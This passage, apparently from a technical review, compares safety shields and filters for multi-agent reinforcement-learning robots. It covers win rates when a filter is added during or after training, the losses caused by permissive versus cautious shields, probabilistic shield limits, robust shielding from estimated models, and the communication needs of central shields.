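| The same, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
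| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| The same, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| The same, filter added later | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a filter makes a robot safer but improves its play only if the robot trained with it. They point to the equal-roles game, where adding the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. The attack-and-defence results are stronger evidence, because three of the four methods lost between 10 and 22 points when the filter was added only after training.

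Even with the filter, about one episode in ten contained a violation. The filtered policy's measured exploitability was 0.11, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the other methods, but this measure covers only opponents from the nine tested methods. An opponent trained specifically to beat the filtered policy might do better. Against a human, the filtered robot scored in seven of ten attacks and held out in seven of ten defences. The best alternative scored in five attacks and held out in six defences, but ten trials of each are too few to establish that the filtered robot is better.

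### From opponents to teammates

Neither theorem covers a team of independent learners. What follows is an inference from the two proofs.

Suppose a central filter is perfect for joint actions and the robots share one reward. If every robot observes the full state, Oh and colleagues' argument still holds, and the best filtered team does exactly as well as the best safe team. If each robot sees only part of the state, the filtered team can do better than any safe team without a filter, because the filter uses information the robots lack. For example, two robots that cannot see each other could both drive towards a crossing and rely on the filter to stop one of them. Removing the filter would remove this coordination as well as the protection.

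The learners must also be able to reach a good equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one they reach. Teammates, however, can get stuck in a poor equilibrium, as the unshielded pairs in Chatterji and Acar's stag hunt did when they settled on hare. A shield that permits both hare and stag does not move the players from hare to stag.

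The filters would also have to change. A filter that guards against every possible move by the other agents can exclude the best joint action when those agents are teammates, though such caution makes sense against an opponent. A contract of the kind Adalat and colleagues use can make that action available again. This works if the contract permits each agent only its optimal action in every state the team reaches, but a designer would already have to know the best policy to write such a contract deliberately.

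### Filters that block too much

Oh and colleagues address the worry about over-cautious filters by recommending the most permissive filter available. Their theorem does not bound the loss when a filter blocks some safe actions.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how large the loss can be. In their test, two robots moved at random on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, both robots reached their targets in 27% of runs and collided in the rest. Two shields each prevented every collision, but the robots reached their targets in 93% of runs under the permissive shield and 5% under the cautious one. The cautious shield often made them stay where they were. On a smaller grid, Q-learners trained under the cautious shield did only slightly better than robots moving at random under the same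 shield.

A perfect shield may not exist if the designer accepts some risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves this with an example in which an agent is sent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and one that leads to failure, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state is therefore acceptable, while one that takes it in both always fails. The shield cannot distinguish these policies because it observes only the state the agent reached. If it allows the fatal action in both states, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

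This limits where the theorem applies, because zero risk is often unattainable. If disturbances have no upper bound, no action is certain to be safe and $\Omega^*$ is empty. Oh and colleagues consider disturbances that are unknown but bounded.

There is also a bound for the case where a designer adds a filter to a finished policy. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) proves that the return then falls by at most

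$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the policy's largest absolute advantage, and $\delta$ is an upper limit on the KL divergence, which measures how much the filter changes the policy's action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005. If a filter projects continuous actions onto the edge of the safe set, the divergence is infinite, so the bound does not apply.

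### Models estimated from data

A shield that is perfect for the wrong model can allow failures or block good actions. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each unknown transition probability and build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. The shield is safe in the real environment with a chosen level of confidence, but it becomes minimally restrictive only as the number of samples grows. In their experiments, shields built from single best estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement.

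Their shield also offers a way around the two-state problem. The agent has to declare in advance how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. It could assign the whole allowance to one state, and the shield would then permit the fatal action only there. The drawback is that the agent has to choose a risk allocation as well as an action.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an action whose estimated risk lies between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks this action, while an optimistic one allows it. By the standard inequality they use, estimating a single probability to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 185 trials, and getting within 5 takes about 740. A robust shield prevents those trials by blocking the action, so the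 estimated range can stay wide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore consider optimistic shields, which let the learner collect the data but allow more risk during training.

### When the shield changes

Oh and colleagues' theorem assumes that the filter stays the same throughout training and use. A shield that adapts to new data breaks this assumption, because each revision changes what a proposed action leads to. The harm may be small if the shield eventually stops changing. In *FAITH*, training the filter alongside the policy gave a return of −220.64, and training a new policy with the finished filter held fixed gave almost the same return, −221.09.

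Adding a filter only after training did more damage in the touchdown game. In *FAITH*'s tests on the Circle task, leaving the filter out of the policy's training cut the return from 19.2 to 9.0. But Yang and Yoshida's Q-learners reached their targets about as often when the permissive shield was added after training as when they had trained with it. The task was tiny, and a Q-table ranks all the actions, so a learner whose first choice is blocked can still fall back on a sensible second choice.

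A shield that runs the same program as in training can still override actions differently in operation if position estimates are noisier or a teammate has a new policy.

### Shields that need every robot's state

A central shield that stays on needs every robot's state and proposed action at every step, as well as time to compute the joint correction. If communication fails, the team has to run without its shield, which it may never have trained to do.

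Yang and Yoshida avoid communication by giving each robot a local shield. The shield tracks all the situations that fit what the robot has observed and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. With little information, there may be no such action. For three randomly moving robots on the 4-by-4 grid, the permissive shield ran out of safe actions in 2% of runs when the robots could see two cells away and in 41% when they could see one. The share of runs in which all the robots reached their targets fell from 53% to 26%.

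Adalat and colleagues similarly require that each agent be able to work out its permitted actions from the current contract and its own observations.

### Reaching the optimum

The best policy may be hard to learn even with a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work, and their convergence result requires enough exploration. A perfect filter can also cause action aliasing, so an override penalty can be useful even if the shield will never be removed.

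Training can also be unstable when several robots learn at once. Wu and colleagues stabilised it by drawing opponents from a pool of earlier policies 35% of the time. A cooperating team could also practise with earlier versions of its members, but Wu and colleagues' experiments include only opponents.
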